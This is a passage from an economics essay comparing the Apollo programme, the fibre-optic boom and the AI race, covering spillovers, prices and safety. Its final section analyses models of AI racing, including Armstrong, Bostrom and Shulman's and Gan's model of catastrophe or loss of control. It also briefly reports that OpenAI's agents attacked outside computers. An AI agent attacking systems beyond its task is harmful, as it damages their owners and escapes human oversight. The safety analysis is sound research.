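The method would miss a benefit that reached every county equally, as would the comparison of wartime clusters. Kantor and Whalley's measure of productivity can also miss benefits to customers, because it relies on revenue. If a chip maker learns to produce twice as many chips with the same staff and halves the price, its revenue stays the same and it looks no more productive, though its customers are much better off. Chip prices fell very quickly, so the method could have missed much of the value of chips, the best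 example of a side benefit.

Economists who model the whole economy have found larger effects. Corrado, Grassi and colleagues (2023), in *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity*, estimate that spillovers from space activity peaked between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. According to *Space exploration and economic growth* (2023), which summarises such work, space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised national output by an average of 2.2 percent after twenty years. This approach can include gains that spread across the country, but it shares the Chase study's problem of separating the effect of space spending from everything else that happened in those decades.

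The two approaches might both be right if most of the benefits came through products that the whole country used, such as satellites. Even then, the Moon race may not have caused those benefits. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) found that the largest surge in space patents came in the 1990s, long after the last Moon landing. The surge coincided with growing demand for satellite communications and with new rules that gave private operators licences and radio frequencies. This evidence is descriptive and cannot prove that the rules caused the surge, but it suggests that much of the commercial value of space depended on a market that the race had not created.

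### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire in their capsule killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee as they rehearsed a countdown on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in good conditions, the crew would have needed at least a minute and a half to open it.

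NASA's review board reported in April that an electrical fault had probably started the fire, but it could not identify the exact source. The board criticised the amount of flammable material in the cabin, the vulnerable wiring, and the lack of a quick way out. The people in charge had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel.

The board did not list Kennedy's deadline among the causes, but it described a rushed programme. The manufacturer delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered 623 more after delivery. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the test and another four pages on the morning itself. The board judged that these revisions came too late for the staff to learn them properly, but that they did not contribute to the fire. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his team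 a few days after the fire that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule".

NASA had also begun to pay contractors for speed. Cornet and colleagues report that it had one contract with financial incentives in 1961 and about 200 in 1966, many of which tied profits to cost, schedule or performance. A 1966 study warned that such contracts might encourage companies to take shortcuts in design and production, but nobody has shown that they had this effect on Apollo 1. The board's evidence makes it likely that haste contributed to the poor preparation, though people in a less hurried programme could also have missed the danger of an unfuelled rocket.

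NASA then stopped flying astronauts for more than twenty months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. They tested the changes by setting fire to full-size models. Astronauts flew again in October 1968, and NASA still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare. The pause delayed the program less than it might seem, because the Moon rocket did not first fly until November 1967 and the lunar lander was also late.

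Several things made it easier for NASA to stop after the fire. Nobody could deny that the capsule had failed, and because the fire happened on the ground, investigators could take the wreck apart and compare it with an identical capsule. The dead were NASA's own astronauts, so the agency suffered directly from its mistake and could not have found another crew willing to fly in the same design. NASA could also fix the hatch itself, without its rival's agreement.

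That April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died after the parachute of his new Soyuz spacecraft failed. Earlier uncrewed Soyuz test flights had gone badly. Soviet crewed flights also stopped until October 1968, so waiting did little to harm NASA's position in the race, although NASA could not have known this when it grounded its astronauts in January.

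## Fibre-optic networks after the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, American long-distance telephone and internet carriers raced to lay fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light through thin strands of glass. They laid far more than their customers could use. By 2002, more than sixty telecom companies had gone bankrupt, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM, and other firms bought their networks cheaply. Private investors paid for nearly all of this race, and no government had promised to buy the result, so it resembles a contest between AI companies more closely than radar, the atomic bomb or Apollo does.

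### Why the carriers built so much

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let more companies compete, cities opened their streets to all of them, and investors were eager to fund them. Some companies already owned strips of land suitable for laying cable, including Qwest, which began as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad, and Williams, which ran gas pipelines. Gerena, a writer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that carriers in Washington, D.C., dug trenches beside cable that competitors had buried a month earlier, until the mayor imposed a moratorium.

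Many carriers and investors also believed a false statistic. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that a trade association later traced the claim to WorldCom, which owned the large internet carrier UUNet. The head of Level 3, one of the new carriers, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved fibre supply could not keep up with demand.

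The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. If traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994, each of the world's 500 million internet users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second. Traffic did grow about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, but after that it only doubled each year.

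The carriers also applied the internet's growth rate to their whole business. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, put the internet at only 10 percent of long-distance capacity at the end of 1997. Private data lines, which were growing by 40 percent a year, took up 45 percent, and telephone calls, which were growing by 10 percent, took up the rest. Over the next four years, total demand therefore grew about fourfold:

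0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

If internet traffic had grown sixteenfold every year, it would have grown more than 6,500-fold in four years. Over the same period, the total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and new equipment raised the capacity of each strand a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

Rivalry helps to explain why nobody corrected the statistic sooner. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network engineers what they had believed at the time. Summarizing their replies, he reported that experienced engineers at large carriers had known by the late 1990s that the claim was false but had not said so in public. Executives at the carrier Genuity decided that contradicting it would make people suspect that Genuity was losing customers to competitors. At AT&T, managers had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold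 each year. When Odlyzko persuaded them that it only doubled, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold and so the company was gaining on its rivals. The story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

A company could fail even if it forecast demand correctly. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned for demand to double each year. It also assumed that competitors would have trouble getting permits, special cable and ships, but several competitors, encouraged by the false statistic, obtained all three.

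### How much fibre, and how much of it was dark

In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. By the end of that year, the total was 460 million kilometres, according to Laser Focus World. The United States had 170 million kilometres, less than a quarter of it in long-distance networks.

Fibre was "lit" if it had equipment at its ends and could carry data. Estimates of how much was lit varied widely. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) put the unused share at 95 percent. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, cited a Merrill Lynch estimate that 35 percent of carriers' fibre was lit. The same study found that carriers used an average of 3 percent of their active capacity, which people often confused with the share of fibre that was lit.

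Neither number measures waste directly. Networks need enough capacity for their busiest moments, and Merrill Lynch estimated that average use had historically been only about 15 percent. Dark fibre can also be a sensible precaution. Carriers spend much more on land rights and digging than on glass, so a company that has already opened a trench may as well bury a cable with up to 432 strands and leave some empty ducts beside it. Manufacturers used such arguments to predict a shortage. The president of their trade association warned in 2002 that by 2003 some people would pick up the phone and get no dial tone. Channel Futures (2001) reported that the research firm TeleChoice thought the dark fibre might run out by 2004, but much of it was still dark a decade later.

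The most careful study of the overbuilding is the economist Christiaan Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004). National carriers advertised 396,125 miles of routes in 2001, up from 82,647 in 1990. Hogendorn went through company filings and maps and found that many carriers were counting the same routes, because they had swapped or bought long-term rights to use one another's ducts and fibre. The carriers owned only 210,516 miles. By total mileage, the industry was as competitive as one with fifteen equal-sized firms, but by owned mileage it was as competitive as one with eight.

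Hogendorn also tested whether the carriers had been racing to claim the market before their rivals. He recorded whether each carrier had expanded its network sharply in a given year, and looked for what predicted these expansions. Companies that are keeping pace with a growing market should build when their rivals build, and slow down after gaining market share. In a race to get in first, recent changes in market share should matter little, and a company should hold back if its rivals have already built. The race model held up for total mileage at three of the four thresholds he used to define a sharp expansion, but failed for owned mileage at three of the four. Hogendorn concluded that the swapping and leasing had been excessive, but the digging had not.

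His conclusion needs some qualification, because each test had only about 100 observations. Hogendorn also measured the length of routes, so a carrier that buried 400 strands looks the same as one that buried 40, and he left out regional networks, which contained most of the country's fibre. Even the owned mileage doubled between 1996 and 2001, and by then the telecom industry's revenue per owned mile was a third lower than in 1990. Still, his figures suggest that the carriers dug fewer redundant routes than the advertised mileage implied. The results also separate new cable from lower prices, which people often credit to the boom together. Much of the competition that pushed prices down came from companies that had dug little or nothing.

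### Why the leftovers were useful

Fibre is unusually likely to remain useful after its original owner is gone. Engineers design it to last 25 or 30 years, and a later owner does not have to pay for the digging again. That owner can also increase its capacity by installing new equipment at the ends, which sends a separate stream of data on each of many colours of light. In 2002 the best equipment could send 800 billion bits per second through a single strand. Odlyzko estimated that average traffic on all American internet backbones (the main long-distance links) combined was less than half of that.

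Bankruptcy let new owners charge much less. Odlyzko, in *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, gives the example of a transatlantic cable that cost 360networks $850 million to build and later sold for $18 million. Running it cost $10 million a year. To cover that and earn 10 percent a year on what it spent on the cable, the builder would have to collect $95 million a year, or about $495 for each megabit per second of working capacity. The buyer would have to collect only $11.8 million a year, or about $61 per megabit per second, to earn the same rate of return, so it could charge an eighth of the price.

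Most of that saving is a transfer from the first investors to later customers. Society used $850 million worth of ships, cable and labour, regardless of who ended up owning the result. If customers would have bought the same capacity at the higher price, their gain equals the investors' loss. The net benefit comes from people who use the cable only because it is cheap, and from whatever they invent with it.

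Fibre also loses some of its value as it ages. Hardy reports that many existing strands were poorly suited to the fastest new equipment, so a carrier might find it cheaper to bury new cable than to use what it had. In 2002 the operators of the first transatlantic fibre cable shut it down because one colour of light on a new cable could carry about eighteen times as much as the entire old cable.

### Did the overbuilding create the later internet?

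Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that fibre from bankrupt companies became the backbone of today's internet, and that internet services could be nearly free because this fibre "basically existed for free". Some of the old fibre did come into use. The share of American research universities and colleges with a dark-fibre link to their internet provider rose from 29 percent in 2005 to 47 percent in 2011, and mobile phone companies bought dark fibre to connect their masts. But Communications of the ACM reported in about 2013 that much of the boom's fibre remained unlit, and that nobody had a clear idea how much. Companies were also burying new cable by then. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles of fibre in the United States, the most since 2000, and much of it went to places and buildings without fibre from the boom.

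For most households in 2001, the slow part of the network was the last mile, the connection between the home and the carrier's network. Many of the new carriers had run out of money before they could build it. At about that time, Odlyzko predicted in *Internet growth myths* that the last mile would matter more than the glut. Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, the number of American broadband lines rose from 7.1 million to an estimated 27 million. The bankrupt long-distance carriers contributed little to this growth, which came mostly from telephone and cable television companies upgrading wires that already ran into people's homes.

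The backbone was also a small part of a household's broadband bill. Odlyzko calculated that a broadband customer needed about 20,000 bits per second of backbone capacity on average. At the price of the time, $100 a month per megabit per second, this cost $2 out of a typical monthly bill of $50. If the glut had never happened and the backbone had cost five times as much, the bill would have been $58. That might have put some people off, but most would still have subscribed.

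Cheap backbone capacity became more important when people began to watch video. At the same price, a customer who needs an average of a million bits per second would cost $100 a month to serve, so online video depended on prices continuing to fall. The glut did much to lower prices early on, but a bankruptcy can wipe out the cost of a cable only once, while engineers can keep reducing the cost of each bit by improving the equipment.

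### What steadier building would have given

Before the boom, long-distance carriers were adding fibre more slowly. The FCC, the American telecom regulator, estimated that their fibre grew by about 8 percent in 1995. At that rate, it would have grown 1.36-fold from 1997 to 2001 instead of fivefold. With the same improvement in equipment, potential capacity would have grown 136-fold while demand grew fourfold.

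If total demand had then doubled every year and equipment had stopped improving, the steady builders would have used up their spare capacity after about five years and the racers after about seven. The race would therefore have postponed the next round of digging by just under two years. The steady builders could also have avoided a shortage by continuing to add fibre in the meantime. This estimate uses national averages, and some busy routes would have filled up much sooner.

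A defender of the boom could object that the equipment might not have improved so quickly without it. Odlyzko's own explanation for the crash was that technology "successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans". If slower building had also meant that equipment improved only tenfold, capacity would have grown about fourteenfold. That would still have been enough for 2001, but the carriers would have had to start digging faster within two years. The better equipment may therefore have contributed more than the surplus fibre, though nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from the boom.

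Steadier building might also have left prices higher. In 1996 the long-distance industry was only as competitive as one with four equal-sized firms, so its companies would have had little reason to cut prices sharply. Hogendorn's results suggest another remedy. If newcomers could compete by leasing fibre from the owners of existing routes, regulators could have encouraged such leases without a race to bury several times as much cable.

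### Two theories of useful bubbles

British railways are some of the best evidence for Carlota Perez's theory that a crash leaves behind capacity for the rest of the economy to use. Between the railway crash of the late 1840s and 1900, the network tripled in length while traffic and revenue grew tenfold, so later generations clearly got a lot of use out of what the speculators had built. But the tripling also means that two-thirds of the 1900 network was built after 1850, so most of it did not depend on the mania.

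Perez's other examples include electricity and the car. These technologies succeeded, so in hindsight any bubble that came before them looks like the start of something important. A fair test would start with a list of bubbles, classify each one using only what people knew at the time, and count how many left something valuable behind. A list made in 2000 would have included fibre, but also many technologies that hardly anyone remembers now.

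The software side of the dot-com boom better supports Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's claim that bubbles coordinate people who invent in parallel. Thompson describes how the most capable servers, made by Sun, were too expensive for websites with millions of users. Hotmail and Yahoo moved work onto cheap standard computers with free software, and Google, founded in 1998, built its whole system that way. The boom had created the users and the pressure to serve them cheaply. However, email, the web and the browser all came before the boom, so it mainly helped them spread.

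In fibre, the same shared belief coordinated investors badly. They all trusted one wrong number and built along the same routes between the same cities, while most homes still had slow connections. Hobart and Huber could answer that fibre without websites would have been worthless, and that neither would have grown as fast alone. But their distinction between good "inflection" bubbles and bad "mean-reversion" ones is much easier to draw afterwards. Investors in 1999 thought the future would be very different from the past, and they were right about the internet but wrong about how much cable it needed. Huber's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Innovation* (2021), also relied on case studies. Hobart has called their book "an exhortation", meant to encourage readers to start something ambitious. That is a reasonable purpose for a book, but it does not require a representative sample of bubbles.

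### Who bore the losses

Noam (2006) estimates that the telecom industry worldwide ran up more than $1 trillion of debt and that its shares lost $4 trillion in value. Much of that $4 trillion had existed only on paper, because the boom had inflated share prices. The waste of real resources was smaller. Odlyzko estimated, in a remark quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

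The damage went beyond the people who had chosen to invest. Hundreds of thousands of employees of carriers and equipment makers lost their jobs. Capital investment by network companies fell by half, and telecom research "withered", in Noam's word, so the loss of research that companies would otherwise have done afterwards offset some of the spillovers from the boom. There was also minor harm to people with no connection to the industry. The Seattle Times interviewed a hair salon owner who had lost business while crews dug up the street outside 28 times in twelve years, and who still had no fibre connection.

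Almost all of these losses were of money or income, and the law has a procedure for companies that cannot pay their debts. A bankruptcy court decides which creditors get paid first, cancels debts that nobody can repay and lets someone else take over the assets. This limits how far the damage can spread, though it does not restore lost careers or shareholders' savings. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in. The 360networks cable still worked after whoever had paid for it lost nearly all of the $850 million.

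## What the race in AI adds, and who receives it

Engineers developed radar to find enemy aircraft, and people later put it to other uses. Fibre-optic cable kept carrying data after the companies that laid it went bankrupt. AI differs because most of its promised benefit is the product that companies are racing to sell. If a model helps to find a cure, the cure is not a by-product of the race in the way that cheap chips were a by-product of going to the Moon.

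The formula for the net effect of racing counts only the difference between B_race and B_alt, so the race should not be credited with everything that AI does. The alternative could be slower competition rather than a world without AI. The same companies would still sell to the same customers and could still undercut one another's prices. But a common rule, which limits the speed of every competitor at once, would slow the training of more capable models.

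### Falling prices

The clearest benefit so far is that AI keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

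Most customers have not saved that much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that list prices across the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. In the last six months, they did not fall. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though the task data covered few of the cheapest models. Both studies can be right, because Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model at each score. Earlier estimates of the decline, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

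Prices fall mainly when a company releases a new model, and companies rarely cut the price of an old one. Half of the fall that Zhu measured came in two months, when the new models included DeepSeek's R1 and small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Slowing all releases would therefore cost customers money. But many of the new models were small ones that did cheaply what larger ones could already do. A common rule that covered only the most capable models would still let companies make these small models, though it would delay some of them, because companies often train small models on the output of larger ones.

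The race mostly gives customers lower prices sooner. Suppose, using invented figures, that the price of a job falls 13-fold a year with the race and 5-fold under slower competition. A job that costs $100 today would cost 59 cents in two years with the race and $4 without it. Without the race, the price would reach 59 cents about fourteen months later. A customer who values the job at $10 would start buying it about six months later. After three years, that customer would gain $9.95 per job with the race and $9.20 without it.

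Investors also pay for part of the saving. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have sold their services at a loss, so some of the fall in price comes from subsidies, not better technology. Much of this is a transfer from investors to customers, as with the transatlantic cable that 360networks lost.

### Too many new models, or too few?

Competition quickly makes AI models obsolete. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models with almost no effort. A leading model typically lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year, and newer models from other companies captured about four fifths of that loss. The economists calculated that at least three quarters of spending on new versions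 replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. Companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI companies invest too little. When a company improves its AI model, it takes some profit from its rivals, which resembles the waste in Loury's model of patent races. But it also gives users a benefit they do not pay for, and the economists estimate that this benefit is larger than the rivals' loss. In their central case, which assumes that rivals do not react, a small improvement is worth 17 percent more to society than to the company.

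That is good evidence for a benefit of competition, but the comparison leaves out safety. If an improvement is worth $100 million to the company, it is worth $117 million to society before counting accidents or misuse. If its expected harm to outsiders exceeds $17 million, the company is investing too much.

### Access and use

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that China's AI industry relies heavily on such open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. This is a large spillover, especially for people in countries with no leading AI company.

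Users would keep moving to open models even if competition slowed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models, each would still lose about 40 percent of its market share a year to open ones. The open models would catch up with the leaders, but the best free model on any given date would be less capable than it would be with a race.

The benefits also depend on what people do with the models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity appeared small. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories and households had to change too. It also argues that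 talk of an arms race hurts countries other than the United States and China by making AI policy look like a choice between two sides.

If slow adoption is what limits the benefits, releasing a stronger model six months sooner adds little to them. But some firms may be waiting for better models. In a November 2026 test listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

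### Discoveries and safety research

A mathematical proof is almost a pure spillover, since anyone can read and use it. Stewart reports that AI has a growing role in mathematics papers.

Suppose two companies have models of similar strength, and one would find a proof a month after the other. If the faster company dropped out, the world would wait only a month longer, so its work, like that of the fourth laboratory in a patent race, brings the result forward very little. But a common rule would delay both companies' models, and probably the result as well. Waiting another year for a theorem does little harm, but people can die waiting for a medicine. IFP suggests that computing power moved away from the riskiest research could go to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Pacing could then speed up some discoveries while delaying others.

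Safety research also benefits from strong models. Some faults appear only once a model is capable enough, as when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in July. Strong models can also do some of the research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

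This is a good argument against having stopped AI development several years ago. It is a weaker argument for hurrying to build the next model, because researchers can keep learning from existing models. Safety researchers would eventually need new models, since some faults of future models may not show up in old ones, but they may not need them as fast as a race would produce them.

### Data-centre spending

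Politicians often count investment itself as a benefit. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how building data centres has affected American output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. This extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 23 cents per dollar. That is close to Kantor and Whalley's 30 cents for Apollo, but here the gain is small mainly because of imports. Furman assumed that three quarters of the spending went abroad, so foreign manufacturers received much of the benefit.

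The stock market boom that accompanied the buildout brings the total effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP. Neither figure includes productivity gains from AI, and Furman cautions in *What If?* that the model may understate effects.

Even 0.6 percent would not be a net benefit, since GDP counts the cost of building a data centre as output whether or not the data centre proves useful. The American economy was also near full employment, so the boom competed with other projects for workers and money. Outside data centres and computing equipment, private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. High interest rates probably explain part of the decline, and the boom helps keep them high, but Furman does not estimate how much of the decline the boom caused.

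Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI companies has also raised the price of memory chips and that the increase is reaching consumer electronics. Part of what laptop buyers lose goes to chip makers, so not all of it is waste. If the companies had spread the same spending over more years, both the boost to output and the pressure on prices would have been smaller.

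### What a crash would leave behind

The buildings and equipment could still be valuable after a crash, as the fibre was. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) puts projected spending between 2025 and 2032 at $10.3 trillion, a larger sum relative to the American economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. How much would remain useful depends on what the money buys.

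Spending in the AI race goes mainly to chips. In Complex Systems' *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist*, Fist estimates that chips make up about 80 percent of the total cost of ownership if they last five or six years. Ben Thompson worried that they would not last long enough to help later users. Microsoft and Alphabet write off their servers over six years. Zhang and colleagues report that Amazon shortened the period to five years for part of its fleet in 2025 because AI was progressing quickly. Fibre lasts far longer than chips, and its owners can upgrade it.

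Better AI models also let old chips get more done when a small new model can do the work of a large old one. But the new model runs even better on a new chip, so the old chip's computing time still loses value.

Byrne Hobart, co-author of *Boom*, has an answer to Thompson, which TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart* (2025) summarises. Power stations take longer to build than chips, and the makers of gas turbines can hold their customers to contracts even if enthusiasm for AI fades. A crash might therefore leave a surplus of cheap electricity, which would make old chips less expensive to run. Their owners could then keep them for years after writing them off in their accounts.

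The size of this effect depends on how fast old chips lose value. Suppose an hour of a chip's time sells for $1 today, the price halves every year, and the chip uses 10 cents of electricity an hour. Its owner should switch it off after about three years and four months. If electricity costs only 4 cents, the owner can keep it running for another sixteen months, but it then earns less than a tenth of what it did at first. If the price of its time falls by only 20 percent a year, the cheaper electricity adds four years. Hobart's argument is therefore strongest if chip progress slows, which would also weaken Thompson's objection.

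Cheap electricity could be worth more to everyone else. Thompson noted in Stratechery that American power generation had barely grown in two decades and that data centres were already short of power. He was most hopeful about solar and nuclear plants, because they cost little to run once bankruptcy has wiped out the cost of building them. Gas plants are a weaker case than Hobart's answer implies, because a new owner still has to buy the gas. The plants would also need connections to places where people want the power.

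Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects data-centre sites and their power supply to last fifteen to twenty years. The buildings are probably harder to put to other uses than the electricity. Chip factories are more flexible, because they can make chips for customers outside AI. TSMC and Samsung are building factories in the United States, and Thompson credits AI with directing attention and money to American dependence on Taiwan for chips. However, he had worried about that dependence for years, and the American government, which now owns part of Intel, has its own reasons to want the factories. AI demand may have made them larger or earlier without being the only cause.

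Unlike chips, inventions do not wear out. Thompson pointed to Extropic, a start-up designing chips based on probabilities, and to Substrate, which is trying to build a new kind of chip-printing machine. He thought neither would have found funding so easily without a bubble. Either company could fail, but if one succeeds, later manufacturers could benefit for decades.

None of these assets is cheap yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and Thompson had by then stopped calling AI a bubble. A crash would also do damage. Hobart mainly fears that investors would abandon AI for years, as many abandoned the internet after 2000. Mark Zuckerberg could start Facebook in a student dormitory in 2004, but advanced AI needs so much money that progress might stop without them. Even someone who thinks bubbles are useful therefore has a reason to prefer steadier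 investment.

### Copying a rival's model

The imitation that spreads AI's benefits also passes its capabilities to rivals. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Chinese models owe to distillation and how much to their developers' own research.

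If free Chinese models owe a lot to distillation from American models, the people around the world who use them are receiving an American spillover. IFP wants the government to help companies prevent this copying so that the United States keeps its lead. Success would shrink the spillover, but it could also give American companies more time to be careful, provided they did not use up the lead racing one another.

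Safeguards may be lost when a model's abilities are copied. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. It loses that control if someone else reproduces the model's abilities and publishes the weights. Open models are a year or less behind, so a dangerous capability could reach ordinary computers about a year after it first appears.

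### Software flaws

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. IFP notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a significant jump in the cybersecurity abilities of the most advanced models.

So far, cyberattacks may not have become worse for people. Epoch AI data that Stewart links to showed no rise in cyber incidents after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

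The danger is that fixing a flaw can take longer than finding it. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix, and then users have to install it. An attacker needs only one computer whose owner has not installed the fix.

Defenders therefore benefit most when they get a capability well before attackers do. Suppose a new model can find flaws that take six months to repair. If its developer has a nine-month lead and lets defenders use the model first, they can finish repairs three months before attackers have anything similar. If competition and distillation cut the same model's lead to three months, attackers have three months to exploit flaws that defenders are still repairing.

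Biological attacks could be much harder to defend against than cyberattacks. IFP reports that current models can design working virus genomes and outperform human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Medical researchers can use these abilities to develop treatments, but attackers might use them to make a dangerous virus. IFP calls a field "offense-dominant" if defences cannot be ready in time for a new threat. Some of biology may fit that description, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software fix.

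## How racing affects safety

A developer that hurries keeps the whole reward for arriving early but shares the harm with its rivals and the public if something goes wrong. This safety externality is the main drawback that premise 4 has to outweigh. Economists have modelled it in several ways, and they disagree about whether companies that share a danger will slow down voluntarily.

### The original model

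*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later writers on AI races build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a precaution level, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they do not care who builds a safe AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

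If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, each of the n teams settles on

s = μ / (e × n)

or on complete precaution if the formula gives more than 1. Take two teams, with μ and e both equal to 1. A team that cuts its precautions by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds one point to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = 0.5, so half of these races end in disaster. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time and has less to lose by being careless. Precaution falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take every precaution and the risk would vanish.

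Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent when each of the two teams knows its own skill. Even a team with the most skill possible then chooses a precaution of only 0.5, and weaker teams choose less to make up for their lower skill. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are illustrations. In the model, the teams also choose their precautions once and cannot react to one another, which affects the results a good deal.

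### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a company agreed to wait. The calculation covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and lets the companies choose how much to devote to capability research.

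The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The hazard is the monthly rate at which such a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

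A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

while a common rule that serves the laboratories' joint interest accepts the month if

V ≥ r

V, the value of a month, is how much the cumulative hazard falls if every laboratory takes one month longer. N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of value each laboratory loses by getting its money a month later. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a larger κ (kappa) means that a lead helps more. The prize share, π (here a variable, not the constant 3.14), is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner.

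Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing laboratory's threshold is then

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

or about 8.3 percent a month. That is 33 times the 0.25 percent that the common rule requires.

An example with invented sums shows where the formula comes from. Three evenly matched laboratories will each be worth $100 billion at the end of the period, and the winner will get another $300 billion, so each expects $200 billion. A month's head start raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which is worth $5 billion, and getting the money a month sooner is worth another $0.5 billion. A laboratory that waits a month alone therefore gives up $5.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of what it expects, and removes only the danger from its own systems, a third of the total. Waiting alone is worthwhile only if the reduction in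 danger from a month's delay by all three would be worth three times as much, or 8.25 percent of what a laboratory expects. If a common rule makes all three wait, their chances of winning don't change, each loses only $0.5 billion, and they get the full reduction in danger.

### What a common rule would change

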